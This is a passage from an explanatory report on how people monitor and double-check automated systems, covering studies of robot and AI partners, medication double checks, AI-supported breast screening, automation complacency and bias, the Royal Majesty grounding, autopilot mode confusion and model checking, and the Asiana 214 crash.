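This is weak evidence for diffusion of responsibility, since participants with the robot did not report feeling less responsible. The result could equally reflect a lapse in attention after 240 boards without a robot error. The study had no group with a human first inspector, and the robot was hidden behind a partition and only pretended to inspect. In an earlier experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020), people put cotton balls into gift bags, working alone, with another person or with a robot. It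 found no difference in performance, although people tended to report less effort with the robot.

Even with the loss of attention, the human and the robot together did well. Panda failed to mark about 5% of all the defects, which only the human could then catch, and people working after it missed about 34% of those. If they left its correct marks in place, the pair missed about 1.8% of defects, while a person alone missed at least 15%. Had people searched as well after Panda as they did alone, the pair would have missed about 0.8%. A second checker can therefore add much less than expected and still be worth having, particularly when the first is a reliable machine.

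### Feeling in control, and taking the blame

*Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026) tested whether software with no body can change people's sense of control over an outcome, a feeling related to responsibility. Participants pressed a key to stop a circle growing on a screen. They lost fewer points the later they stopped it, but they lost the most if they waited until it turned red. In some blocks they worked alone, and in others they had a virtual partner called Bobby, a smiling emoji that could also stop the circle.

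In the first experiment (123 people analysed), average ratings of control on a 100-point scale fell from 69 when people worked alone to 63 with Bobby, a small effect of 0.28 standard deviations. In the second (102 people), they fell from 72 to 62, or 0.58 standard deviations. The second experiment also included blocks in which Bobby could watch but not act. Ratings there averaged 70, not reliably different from those for working alone, so the drop depended on Bobby being able to act. The ratings came only from trials on which the participant pressed the key, so people felt less in control even when they had stopped the circle themselves.

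An indirect measure gave the opposite result. People tend to perceive a deliberate action and its result as closer together in time than they are, and some psychologists treat this compression as a sign of an unconscious sense of agency. The compression was slightly stronger when participants were with Bobby than when they were alone. However, researchers dispute whether it measures agency at all, and in the second experiment it did not differ reliably between blocks in which Bobby could act and blocks in which Bobby could only watch.

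In the first experiment, participants pressed the key on 68% of trials with Bobby and 82% of trials alone. This is not good evidence of loafing, because Le and colleagues had programmed Bobby to act on 30% of trials if the circle grew large enough, so it sometimes acted before the participant did. Feeling less control over an outcome also differs from feeling less duty to act. A technician may feel that the safety of a line depends only partly on her and still feel fully obliged to test it.

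In *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* (Dolan, 2026), the researchers acknowledged that they did not test a human partner. They also told participants that Bobby would be sad if nobody stopped the circle, so the effect may differ with software that isn't presented as having feelings. Burke's doctoral thesis, *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners*, does report lower ratings of control whether participants believed their partner was a person, a robotic avatar or a preprogrammed computer. However, Ciardo and colleagues (2020) found the reduction with a physical robot but not with a mechanical pump.

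*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* found that people assigned more responsibility to a human whose partner was an AI than to one whose partner was human, which may seem to contradict all this. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had done something wrong, such as discriminating against loan applicants, and divided responsibility between the members on a slider from 0 to 100. In the first study, when participants imagined being on the team themselves, they gave themselves 48 points with an AI partner and 41 with a human one. In the later studies, the difference ranged from 9 to 14 points. It was about the same for a filing error as for falsified financial records. Participants thought the AI had less freedom to choose its actions, and this perception statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect in the study that measured it.

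These results don't rule out diffusion, because the studies didn't include a comparison with people working alone. A loan officer who assigns herself 48 out of 100 points of responsibility with an AI partner takes more than she would with a colleague, but presumably less than if she had processed the loans alone. The slider also makes participants divide a fixed total, so it cannot show whether both members felt strongly responsible or neither did.

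Participants also assigned blame after a known mistake, which is different from feeling a duty to check beforehand. People might check more carefully if they expected to take the blame, and Cymek's result with individual feedback makes this plausible, but the bank studies did not measure checking. The researchers did not preregister the studies, and they call for research on behaviour.

### Double-checking medicines

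Hospitals often require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before one of them gives it to a patient. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019) reports that this reduces medication errors by about 30%, but notes that high-quality studies are scarce and that double-checking is a relatively weak safeguard. In other industries, it says, a supervisor checking someone else's work may miss 10% of errors or more. A second nurse who missed 10% of the first nurse's errors would reduce errors by 90%. A 30% reduction means that she misses 70%, which is between high and complete dependence on Swain and Guttmann's scale.

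The most informative field study is Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in which observers at an Australian children's hospital followed nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of them. Nurses complied in more than 90% of cases, but only 36 doses, or 1%, received an independent check. In nearly all the others, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the dose she had just calculated. Westbrook and colleagues call this a primed check. In this report's terms, the second nurse received an assurance along with the request to check.

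When the hospital required a double check, doses that got one were not significantly less likely to contain an error than doses that didn't (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). Because so few checks were independent, the study provides almost no evidence about how well an independent check works. It does show that two people may sign for a dose under such a rule without each making their own check.

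Nurses also chose to double-check about a quarter of the doses for which the hospital did not require it, and those doses had fewer errors (odds ratio 0.71). A nurse who asks for help because something looks odd probably gets more careful attention than one who needs a routine second signature. But the nurses who ask may also be more careful in general, and an observational study cannot fully separate these explanations. A systematic review by Koyama and colleagues (2020) found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking reduces errors or harm compared with single checking.

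### A machine as second reader

Breast screening offers better evidence that a machine can be a useful checker. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. Dembrower and colleagues (2023) tested whether AI could replace one of them, using mammograms from 55,581 women in Stockholm. One radiologist plus the software detected 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists. However, two radiologists still read every mammogram during the study, so it did not test how a radiologist reads after the software has replaced her colleague.

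MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, changed how radiologists worked. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or lower, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, on higher-risk mammograms, marks on suspicious areas.

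Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and reduced the number of readings by 44%. False-positive rates were nearly the same, at 1.5% and 1.4%. The number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next appointment, is a better measure of benefit than the number of cancers found at screening, because some of those tumours would never have caused harm.

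Gommers and colleagues (2026) published that result in *The Lancet*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The difference could have been due to chance, but it met the trial's preset standard for showing that AI-supported screening was no worse. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of healthy women it correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

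There are good reasons a machine might do better here than a second person. The software gives the same score whoever reads the mammogram next, so it cannot loaf. It may also miss different cancers from those that radiologists miss, which would make their errors less dependent. The trial also kept the second radiologist for the mammograms most likely to show cancer. MASAI compared one whole way of working with another, so its results don't show how much each of these contributed. It also used a single AI system in one country.

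The arrangement could still allow the failures seen with Panda. If the software gives a cancer a low score, only one radiologist reads the mammogram, and she knows the score while she reads. The interval-cancer results suggest that any cancers missed this way did not outweigh the gains over the whole trial, but they cannot show how carefully radiologists read the mammograms scored as low risk.

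## Automation complacency and automation bias

A radiologist who knows that software has scored a mammogram as low risk may read it less closely, which is automation complacency. If she notices a faint shadow but dismisses it because of the low score, that is automation bias.

Complacency concerns how a person monitors the automation, so it can be present even when nothing goes wrong. The technician who glances at the voltage display every half hour is complacent even if the display is correct all night. Bias shows only when he has to make a decision. He makes an omission error if the line becomes live and he does nothing because the display gives no warning. If he follows the display's advice and starts work although his handheld voltage detector shows that the line is live, he makes a commission error.

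Complacency and automation bias are hard to separate in an omission error. An operator who missed a voltage problem may not have been looking, or may have taken the lack of a warning to mean that nothing was wrong. Parasuraman and Riley classify both as "misuse", their term for relying on automation too much.

### Twenty minutes with a steady machine

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The participants had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

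For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those with the changing one. When participants only had to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability.

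The failures were easy enough to see, but people missed them when they also had to attend to the tracking and fuel tasks. Such competing demands are normal in a cockpit or control room. Detection depended on whether the automation's reliability stayed constant as well as on how high it was. If the constant-low and constant-high reliability groups were about the same size, together they had roughly as many failures to catch as the people whose automation alternated between the two levels, yet they caught fewer.

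Simple learning may be enough to explain complacency, without assuming that operators are lazy or trust automation too much. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer model in which networks of simple units learn from experience. The model reproduced the complacency effect, the benefit of varying the automation's reliability, and the influence of task complexity. It also reproduced the effect of a known remedy, periodically returning control to the operator. However, the model could fit these findings without learning the way people do.

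### Following an aid that is wrong

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had people do a simulated flight task with or without a very reliable but not perfect computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. People without the computer did better on the monitoring task. Those who had it missed events when it gave no prompt, and they followed wrong recommendations that contradicted their training and the other instruments, which were always correct.

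The commission errors are harder to explain by inattention. A person who misses an unannounced event may have been looking elsewhere, but a recommendation draws attention to the matter that needs checking. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers traced omissions to lapses in vigilance, and commissions to a combination of overlooking other information and believing the machine's judgement was superior.

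That follow-up, *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), tested accountability as a remedy. Participants made fewer errors of both kinds when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or decision accuracy. This fits the finding that people who share a monitoring task check more when they expect individual feedback.

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues ran a similar test with professional pilots from "glass cockpits", in which computer screens have replaced most of the dials. This time, imposing accountability had no significant effect on performance, perhaps because pilots' licences already depend on their decisions. In a later analysis of the data, pilots who said they felt accountable did better, but this was only a correlation, and careful pilots may both feel accountable and check more. Even if the feeling does help, an employer would find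 it much harder to produce than to impose accountability.

People may also accept more of a machine's errors when rejecting them takes extra work. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked whether an AI had extracted the right values from tables in companies' greenhouse gas emissions reports. Participants who had to supply the right value whenever they flagged an error were more likely to let wrong values through than those who only had to flag it. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. An organisation that requires a written reason only for rejecting a suggestion may therefore be encouraging reviewers to accept everything.

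### How attention drifts away

Researchers long studied complacency mainly in people monitoring machines and bias mainly in people taking advice from them. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed both sets of studies and proposed that complacency and bias are overlapping effects of where people direct their attention. One technician's year with a new voltage display illustrates their model.

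An operator's initial readiness to rely on the display depends partly on their own attitudes and partly on the equipment, including its reliability, its consistency and how much of the job it does. This readiness has little effect while the operator has nothing else to do. When they must also answer the radio, write the log and plan the next job, the display is the safest thing to neglect, so they shift their attention to the other tasks.

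The display then works correctly all day. He has given it less attention and nothing bad has happened, so he becomes more willing to rely on it and gives it slightly less attention the next day. This loop continues for as long as the display works. He may stop looking at the raw voltage readings, or he may look at them without taking in what they show. The second possibility would explain why the students who inspected circuit boards after a robot uncovered as much of each board but found fewer defects.

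If an automated display fails while the operator's attention is elsewhere, a missing warning leads to an error of omission, and wrong advice leads to an error of commission. An operator who notices the failure trusts the display less and watches it more closely for a time, but this gradually wears off over long periods in which the display performs well.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. In their model, ordinary practice is part of the cause, because operators learn to check less with each uneventful day. Expertise helps technicians interpret a reading only if they attend to it, and experienced technicians tend to have more tasks competing for their attention. Similarly, wrong suggestions from decision-support software make radiologists of all experience levels less accurate at interpreting mammograms.

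Practice with automation that sometimes fails should work better, because noticing a failure interrupts the loop. The benefit of varying reliability in the 1993 experiment supports this. However, the review also concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, so people who watch a machine more closely may still not overrule it.

### The first failure after long success

If the loop holds, people should cope worst with the first failure after a long run of success. The danger may also grow with how much the machine does, because a person who does less has fewer reasons to check on it. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares automation to a tree that falls harder the taller it is, since more automation helps more when it works but does more harm when it fails.

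He and his colleagues tested this with a simulated version of a NASA robotic arm. Operators had to combine three camera views to move a load to its target without hitting anything. Some did this by hand, others followed an orange line that showed the correct path, and a third group supervised an autopilot that followed the line. Operators practised for several hours with perfect guidance and then completed six more trials without a failure. On the seventh, the system had the wrong coordinates, and the path led into a table. The warning that the arm was close to a hazard also failed.

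In the routine trials, performance improved with the amount of automation. On the seventh trial, the arm hit the table or entered a forbidden zone most often when operators had the autopilot. The orange line alone provided much of the routine benefit and hurt performance very little when it was wrong. This may be because an operator who steers along a line has to keep looking at where it leads. The result suggests that a utility could gain much of the benefit of automation by having software display the switching sequence and a technician carry it out.

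Wickens also cites a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues with the same trade-off across many studies. People understood less of what was happening when the automation did more, but that effect was weak, and a correlation doesn't show that poor understanding caused the poor response to failures.

Designers would prefer to keep the autopilot and reduce the harm when it fails. In two experiments in Singapore, 48 people with experience of air traffic control used software that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. The software gave perfect advice for several blocks, then recommended a manoeuvre that would have sent one aircraft into another's path. Ordinary radar screens show aircraft from above, so the new conflict was hard to see if it involved a climb or a descent. Half the participants also had a display that showed the aircraft from the side.

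Participants without the extra display resolved far fewer conflicts the first time the advice was wrong. The display removed much of this loss and slightly improved routine performance. This result is more encouraging than the evidence on accountability. The display gave people the information they needed to check the advice, in a form they could take in quickly, and did not rely on them deciding to be more careful. But nobody has yet compared it with lower levels of automation in the same experiment, so it is unclear how far it closes the gap.

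### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, carrying 1,509 people from Bermuda to Boston, ran aground on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. Its officers thought the ship was about 17 miles further east, in the shipping lanes. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

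The GPS receiver calculated the ship's position from satellite signals and passed it to the autopilot. If the receiver lost the signals, it switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known position and the ship's heading and speed. Dead reckoning becomes less accurate over time because wind and current push a ship off course. About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda at noon on 9 June, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose and the receiver switched to dead reckoning.

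The receiver chirped for one second and displayed, in very small characters, "DR", for dead reckoning, and "SOL", which meant that it had no satellite position. It was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat, and the installer had not connected it to an external alarm.

The autopilot could not detect the change. Raytheon, which made the receiver, had programmed it to flag such data as invalid and assumed that any equipment using the data would read the flag. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, assumed that a GPS receiver without satellites would send blank fields or stop transmitting, so it did not program the autopilot to look for the flag.

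As a further safeguard, the autopilot kept its own dead-reckoning estimate, and a loud alarm sounded if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both estimates came from the same compass and speed instrument, so comparing them no longer provided any independent check. They agreed almost perfectly while the ship drifted west, and the alarm never sounded.

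Three officers took turns on the bridge in four-hour watches. Between the loss of the GPS signal and the grounding, they stood nine watches and handed over eight times. At the master's request, they plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart was bound to agree with the electronic map. All three knew what "DR" and "SOL" meant, but they testified that they had not seen the letters, which were on the same small screen as the coordinates.

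The ship also carried Loran-C, which finds a position from radio stations on land and did not depend on the loose cable. The chief officer testified that he compared it with the GPS at five and six o'clock on the last afternoon and found a difference of about one mile. If the ship had drifted at a steady rate, the difference at five o'clock would have been about 14 miles. The NTSB found no evidence of a fault in the Loran-C and concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

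At about a quarter to seven, the chief officer saw an object on the radar where he expected the buoy that marks the entrance to the shipping lanes. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck about 15 miles to the west. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye. When the master telephoned to ask about the buoy, the chief officer replied that they had passed it and that he had detected it on radar. He didn't mention that he hadn't seen it, and the master didn't ask whether he had.

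The second officer took over from the chief officer at eight o'clock. They discussed traffic, course, speed and position, but not how the chief officer had identified the buoy. The second officer was therefore assured of the ship's position without learning how weak the check behind it was. He then reduced the range of the only radar in use from 12 miles to 6. At 12 miles, he would have been able to detect Nantucket.

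Over the next two hours, lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights on the side where the officers expected only open sea. The red lights were on Nantucket. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. When the next buoy did not appear, he told the master twice that he had seen it. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. Shortly after ten o'clock, a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead, and the ship struck the shoal at 10:25.

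A depth alarm could have warned them as much as 40 minutes earlier. The officers normally set it to sound with three metres of water under the keel, but it was still at zero, the setting for harbour.

The voyage involved both complacency and bias. Through nine watches, the officers failed to notice two letters beside the coordinates. This was poor monitoring, and it led to an omission error that lasted about 33 hours. The second officer's errors on the last evening showed bias, because he followed the electronic map despite evidence against it. His false report to the master was dishonest, which neither concept covers, but he seems to have believed that he was only supplying a detail the GPS had already confirmed.

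The NTSB named overreliance on automation as part of the probable cause, together with inadequate training, poor design and the second officer's failure to act on the warnings. It also borrowed the idea of "primary/backup inversion" from an earlier paper by Wiener and Curry. The letters on the receiver were the main indication that the GPS had lost its signal, but the officers had come to rely only on the alarm, which was a backup.

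They had some reason to, because on earlier voyages brief losses of the GPS signal had usually set off the alarm and made the electronic map jump about. The officers had learned to take a quiet alarm and a steady map as signs of a good signal. They had no experience of the alarm staying quiet during a long failure.

### When looking less is reasonable

A person's attention is limited, so looking at one instrument means not looking at another, and people have less reason to check an instrument that rarely fails. Someone who divides attention well will therefore check a reliable instrument only occasionally, and sooner or later it will fail between checks. This means a missed failure does not show that the person was monitoring badly. Moray and Inagaki (2000) used similar reasoning to question much of the research on complacency.

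A simple calculation shows how often a person should look. Suppose that each look at a display costs c, that the display fails λ times an hour on average, and that each hour of unnoticed failure costs L. If looks are T hours apart, looking costs c/T per hour. A failure goes unnoticed for half the interval on average, so failures cost λLT/2 per hour. The total is lowest when these two amounts are equal, which gives

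T = √(2c/(λL)).

If checking a display costs $1 in lost attention, the display fails once in 10,000 hours, and each hour of unnoticed failure costs $20,000, the best interval between checks is one hour. If the display becomes four times as reliable, the best interval doubles to two hours, so a technician who checks half as often may have adjusted correctly to better equipment. But if each hour of unnoticed failure costs a hundred times as much, a technician with the original display should check every six minutes. A long record of success is evidence of how rarely the display fails, not of how much a failure would cost, so people who judge only by that record will check too seldom when a failure would be catastrophic.

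Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) raised a more basic objection, that "complacency" often just renames the outcome. An investigator learns that an officer missed a warning, calls him complacent, and then cites complacency as the reason he missed it. If the missed warning is the only evidence of complacency, the explanation is circular and nothing could disprove it.

Both are good objections to inferring complacency from an accident, and they also apply to some experiments. The 1993 study compared how many failures participants detected, which does not directly show how often they looked. The participants might also have been dividing their attention sensibly. When a machine's reliability varies, people have reason to check it more often, to see whether it has entered a bad period.

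Researchers can measure looking separately from its results by recording eye movements or counting how often people open the raw readings, as Cymek, Jahn and Manzey did in their simulated chemical plant. Wickens and his colleagues found that operators of the robotic arm looked less at the process when the automation did more. Measuring looking directly avoids the circularity of judging it by its results, since a person can look too seldom without missing anything, but it doesn't show that the person looked less often than was reasonable.

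To settle that, an experiment would need to tell participants the failure rate and the penalty for each error, calculate beforehand how often they should look, and record how often they did. Participants who looked much less often than the calculated rate would have been complacent, whether or not a failure occurred, while those who looked at about that rate and still missed a failure would have been unlucky. The experiment should also vary the stakes while keeping reliability the same. If people looked more often when more was at stake, by about as much as the formula requires, much of what researchers call complacency would be a sensible use of attention. If the stakes made little difference, Moray and Inagaki's defence would largely fail.

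Field investigators seldom have these numbers, but they can sometimes do without them. The *Royal Majesty* drifted by about half a mile an hour, so one careful comparison with the Loran-C in each four-hour watch would have revealed the error long before the ship came near the shoals. Reading two letters next to coordinates that an officer was already copying would have taken almost no time. Leaving out both checks for nine watches in a row was unreasonable under any plausible value placed on an officer's attention.

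## Mode confusion

The officers of the *Royal Majesty* monitored their GPS receiver poorly and were also confused about its mode. They believed it was still using satellites after it had switched to dead reckoning.

Mode confusion can lead to a mode error, an action that suits one mode when the machine is in another. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) gives the example of someone who presses the power button on a universal remote to turn on the DVD player, but turns off the television because the remote is still in TV mode. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a textbook chapter, treats mode errors as a breakdown between human and machine, since they require both a user who has lost track of the mode and a device that responds differently to the same input depending on its mode.

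Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe an airliner in which pilots use one display to enter either a vertical speed or a flight path angle. Descents of 2,500 feet a minute and 2.5 degrees look almost the same on it. At 140 knots, a 2.5-degree descent loses about 600 feet a minute, so a pilot who meant to enter the angle but was in vertical speed mode could descend about four times as fast as intended.

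An indirect mode change is one the machine makes without a direct command. An autopilot may change mode when the aircraft reaches a preset altitude, or to keep the aircraft within safe limits. A pilot can also trigger a change without knowing it, as in Sarter and Woods's example of the Airbus A320 that crashed at Bangalore in 1990. The aircraft was within 200 feet of an altitude the crew had selected earlier, so the autopilot had begun to level off. Selecting a lower altitude during that phase put the autopilot into "open descent", in which the engines idle and the aircraft keeps up its speed by losing height. The crew discovered the mode change ten seconds before impact.

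An automation surprise occurs when an automated system behaves in a way its operator doesn't expect. Mode confusion is a common cause, but a typing mistake can also cause one. Mode confusion can last for hours without surprising anyone, as it did on the *Royal Majesty*.

### What pilots failed to predict or notice

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline. Of the 135 who replied, about two-thirds agreed that the aircraft's automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes or features they did not understand. Agreement with the second statement was 54% among pilots who had never flown another glass-cockpit aircraft and 11% among those who had. With so few replies, the percentages may not represent the other pilots well, since those with experiences to report had more reason to answer.

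Twenty-eight of the pilots' reports concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded. In most of these, the pilot had asked for a steady rate of climb or descent that was too high for the aircraft to stay within its target speed range. The autopilot then switched to a mode that protects the speed, which could change the rate dramatically without any action by the crew.

Other pilots knew which mode they were in but not what it would do. In one incident, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of 31,000, and the crew did not update the cruising altitude in the flight computer. The aircraft therefore flew past the point where it should have started down, while its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. When the pilots started the descent, the computer set a rate of 6,000 feet a minute to return to the planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

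Sarter and Woods then tested 20 airline pilots individually on an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 in service for an average of about 1,000 hours, and six were finishing their training on it. An instructor acted as the second pilot and as air traffic control.

Before takeoff, the instructor asked each pilot how to abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. Until the aircraft reaches 64 knots, its autothrottle, which adjusts engine thrust automatically, pushes the throttles forward to takeoff power. If the pilot pulls them back without disconnecting the autothrottle, they advance again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out the disconnection. One of the four who included it thought it was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen without it. This error is the reverse of the one on the *Royal Majesty*, because the autothrottle still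 has control that the pilot believes he has taken back.

Only five pilots could name both of the main mode indications they should see during the takeoff run. Five knew the altitude at which the go-around mode, used to abandon a landing, becomes available. Seven did not know any way to leave the automatic approach mode once it had locked on to the runway's guidance signals, though a pilot might need to leave it quickly to avoid another aircraft.

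Late in the flight, the experimenters cut the glideslope signal, which guides an aircraft down to the runway. The glideslope indicator disappeared from a display the pilots were looking directly at, yet some took several minutes to notice. The experimenters did not time the delays precisely, but the delays suggest that removing a symbol is a poor way to alert pilots to a failure.

Pilots also made mistakes when giving tasks to the automation. Five of the six trainees and two of the 14 experienced pilots entered a new target at least once without engaging a mode that would pursue it. They were surprised when the aircraft did not respond. A human colleague who heard a new altitude would probably have understood that the pilot wanted to go there.

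Sarter and Woods chose events that earlier pilots had found difficult, so these results cannot show how often such errors happen in service. Some of the answers were about hypothetical events, and a few pilots argued that in a real aborted takeoff they would have held the throttles back by hand. But surveys may understate the problem. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this," and people cannot report gaps in their knowledge that they have not discovered.

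### Two state machines

Designers can look for some of these traps before anyone flies the aircraft. They describe the machine as a state machine, a set of states with rules for how each input changes one state into another. They describe what the operator believes about the machine, called the operator's mental model, in the same way. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, had a computer run the two descriptions together through every possible sequence of inputs to see whether they ever disagreed. This kind of exhaustive search is loosely called model checking.

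Suppose the machine is in state s and the pilot's mental model is in state t. An input x changes the machine's state to f(s, x) and the mental model's state to g(t, x). The inputs include events, such as approaching a chosen altitude, as well as the pilot's actions. Let P(s) be true if the machine will stop the aircraft's climb, and let Q(t) be true if the pilot expects it to. A computer search starts from a pair of states in which P and Q agree, and applies every input to every pair it reaches. If it finds a pair in which P(s) and Q(t) differ, the inputs that led there show how the machine can surprise the pilot. The search must finish because the number of pairs is finite.

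Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour simulated missions. In his simplified description, the autopilot has four pitch modes, which govern how the aircraft climbs or levels off. Two are for climbing, one at a chosen vertical speed and the other at a chosen airspeed. The others are altitude capture, which levels the aircraft off smoothly, and altitude hold, which keeps it level. The pilot can also arm or disarm a separate capture setting. If it is armed, the autopilot enters altitude capture as the aircraft nears the selected altitude and disarms the setting at the same moment.

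The pilot's mental model has only two states, "will level off" and "will not level off". He believes that once he has armed the setting, the aircraft will level off at the selected altitude unless he disarms the setting, and that the pitch mode affects only how the aircraft climbs. The machine has eight possible states, so there are at most 16 pairs of machine and pilot states.

| Input | Pitch mode | Capture setting | Will the machine level off? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
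|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | Off | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Armed | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears selected altitude | Altitude capture | Off | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | Off | **No** | **Yes** |

The computer found this sequence in 0.24 seconds. The autopilot changes mode indirectly at the second input, but its behavior doesn't diverge from the pilot's mental model until the third. After the second input, the aircraft will still level off because it is already in altitude capture. The pilot's next action takes it out of that mode, and the setting that would have stopped the climb is no longer armed. The same action would have been harmless a few seconds earlier.

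In the NASA simulator, air traffic control cleared a crew to climb to 5,000 feet. The autopilot entered altitude capture, and a tenth of a second later the captain turned the vertical-speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute. As the aircraft climbed through its assigned altitude, he said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." The setting had armed, but then disarmed. He levelled the aircraft off at about 5,500 feet, where another aircraft could have been.

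Nobody could have read and understood a mode display in a tenth of a second, so it would be wrong to blame the captain for not looking. He might still have noticed the new mode before the aircraft reached 5,000 feet.

Leveson and Palmer had found the same trap by inspecting a formal description by hand, and suggested keeping the capture setting armed until the aircraft was level. When Rushby added this repair, the computer found a new disagreement. If the pilot selected altitude hold on the way up, the repaired autopilot would disarm the setting while the pilot thought it was still armed. Rushby fixed that, and the search found another disagreement, which arose if the pilot pressed the capture button again after altitude capture had begun. After a further change, the two descriptions agreed in every state the computer could reach.

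Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by letting the pilot's mental model flip at random to the wrong state. When the model included a light that showed whether the setting was armed, and the pilot checked it before every action, the search found no case in which the pilot would wrongly predict the result of an action. A light can help only if it shows what the pilot needs to know, and Rushby cites work by Degani and Heymann on an autopilot then in service whose displays did not give pilots enough information to predict what certain actions would do.

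These results depend on the descriptions being right. Rushby said that he did not know whether his description matched the real autopilot, and he chose a plausible mental model without measuring what pilots believed. His method can find a trap but cannot measure how often pilots fall into it, and it does not address lapses of attention. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, likewise describe formal verification as proving properties of a model of a system. Formal verification can check more of the possible sequences than a simulator trial, because test pilots can fly only a small fraction of them.

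### A handoff that nobody notices

The autopilot was going to stop the climb until the captain turned the wheel. After that, only he could stop it, but he did not know that the task had passed to him. He had caused the handoff himself, with an action he thought concerned something else.

The autopilot stopped protecting against the hazard at once, whether or not the captain was ready to take over. A sender who follows AHRQ's hospital guidance would instead wait for the receiver to accept.

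The captain relied on the autopilot, which had been set to do the job a moment earlier. This differs from diffusion of responsibility, because he was not hoping that someone else might do a job he could have done. He was more like the evening technician who read "Line 4 isolated" and believed the test was done. Both relied on an assurance, and the captain's had been true when he received it.

This section concerns mode errors in which a machine stops guarding against a hazard while the operator believes it is still doing so. Some mode errors, such as turning off the television by mistake, are not failed handoffs because the person loses no protection.

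### Asiana Airlines flight 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) records that three of the 291 passengers died and 49 passengers and crew were seriously injured.

The autothrottle was initially in speed mode, controlling airspeed. *B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013*, an account on the aviation safety website SKYbrary, explains that the crew had agreed to maintain 180 knots until five nautical miles from the runway. By then the aircraft was well above the normal three-degree path. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected "flight level change", a mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude selected on the control panel. That altitude was 3,000 feet, set in case the crew abandoned the landing. The aircraft was already below it,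 so it began to climb.

The autothrottle had switched from speed mode to thrust mode. In flight level change mode, the autothrottle supplies thrust, and the autopilot holds the airspeed by raising or lowering the nose. Control of airspeed had therefore passed from the autothrottle to the autopilot.

The pilot flying responded to the climb by disconnecting the autopilot and pulling the thrust levers back to idle. Moving the levers put the autothrottle into its hold mode, in which it does not control airspeed. From then on, only the pilots could control it. According to SKYbrary, none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change to hold.

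The crew nearly returned the autothrottle to speed mode by accident. The pilot flying called for "flight director off", meaning the guidance that shows pilots how to steer. With the autopilot disconnected, turning off both pilots' flight directors would have restored that mode, but NTSB investigators found that the two were never off at the same time. Some pilots had an informal practice of switching both off and on again, but the 777's operating and training manuals did not mention it.

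The aircraft dropped below the correct glide path at about 500 feet, descending at 1,200 feet a minute with its engines still at idle. The approach did not meet the criteria for a stable approach, and nobody made the callouts due at 500 feet. At 90 feet, with the airspeed down to 110 knots, the pilot monitoring said "speed" and then increased the thrust himself, but it was too late to avoid the seawall.

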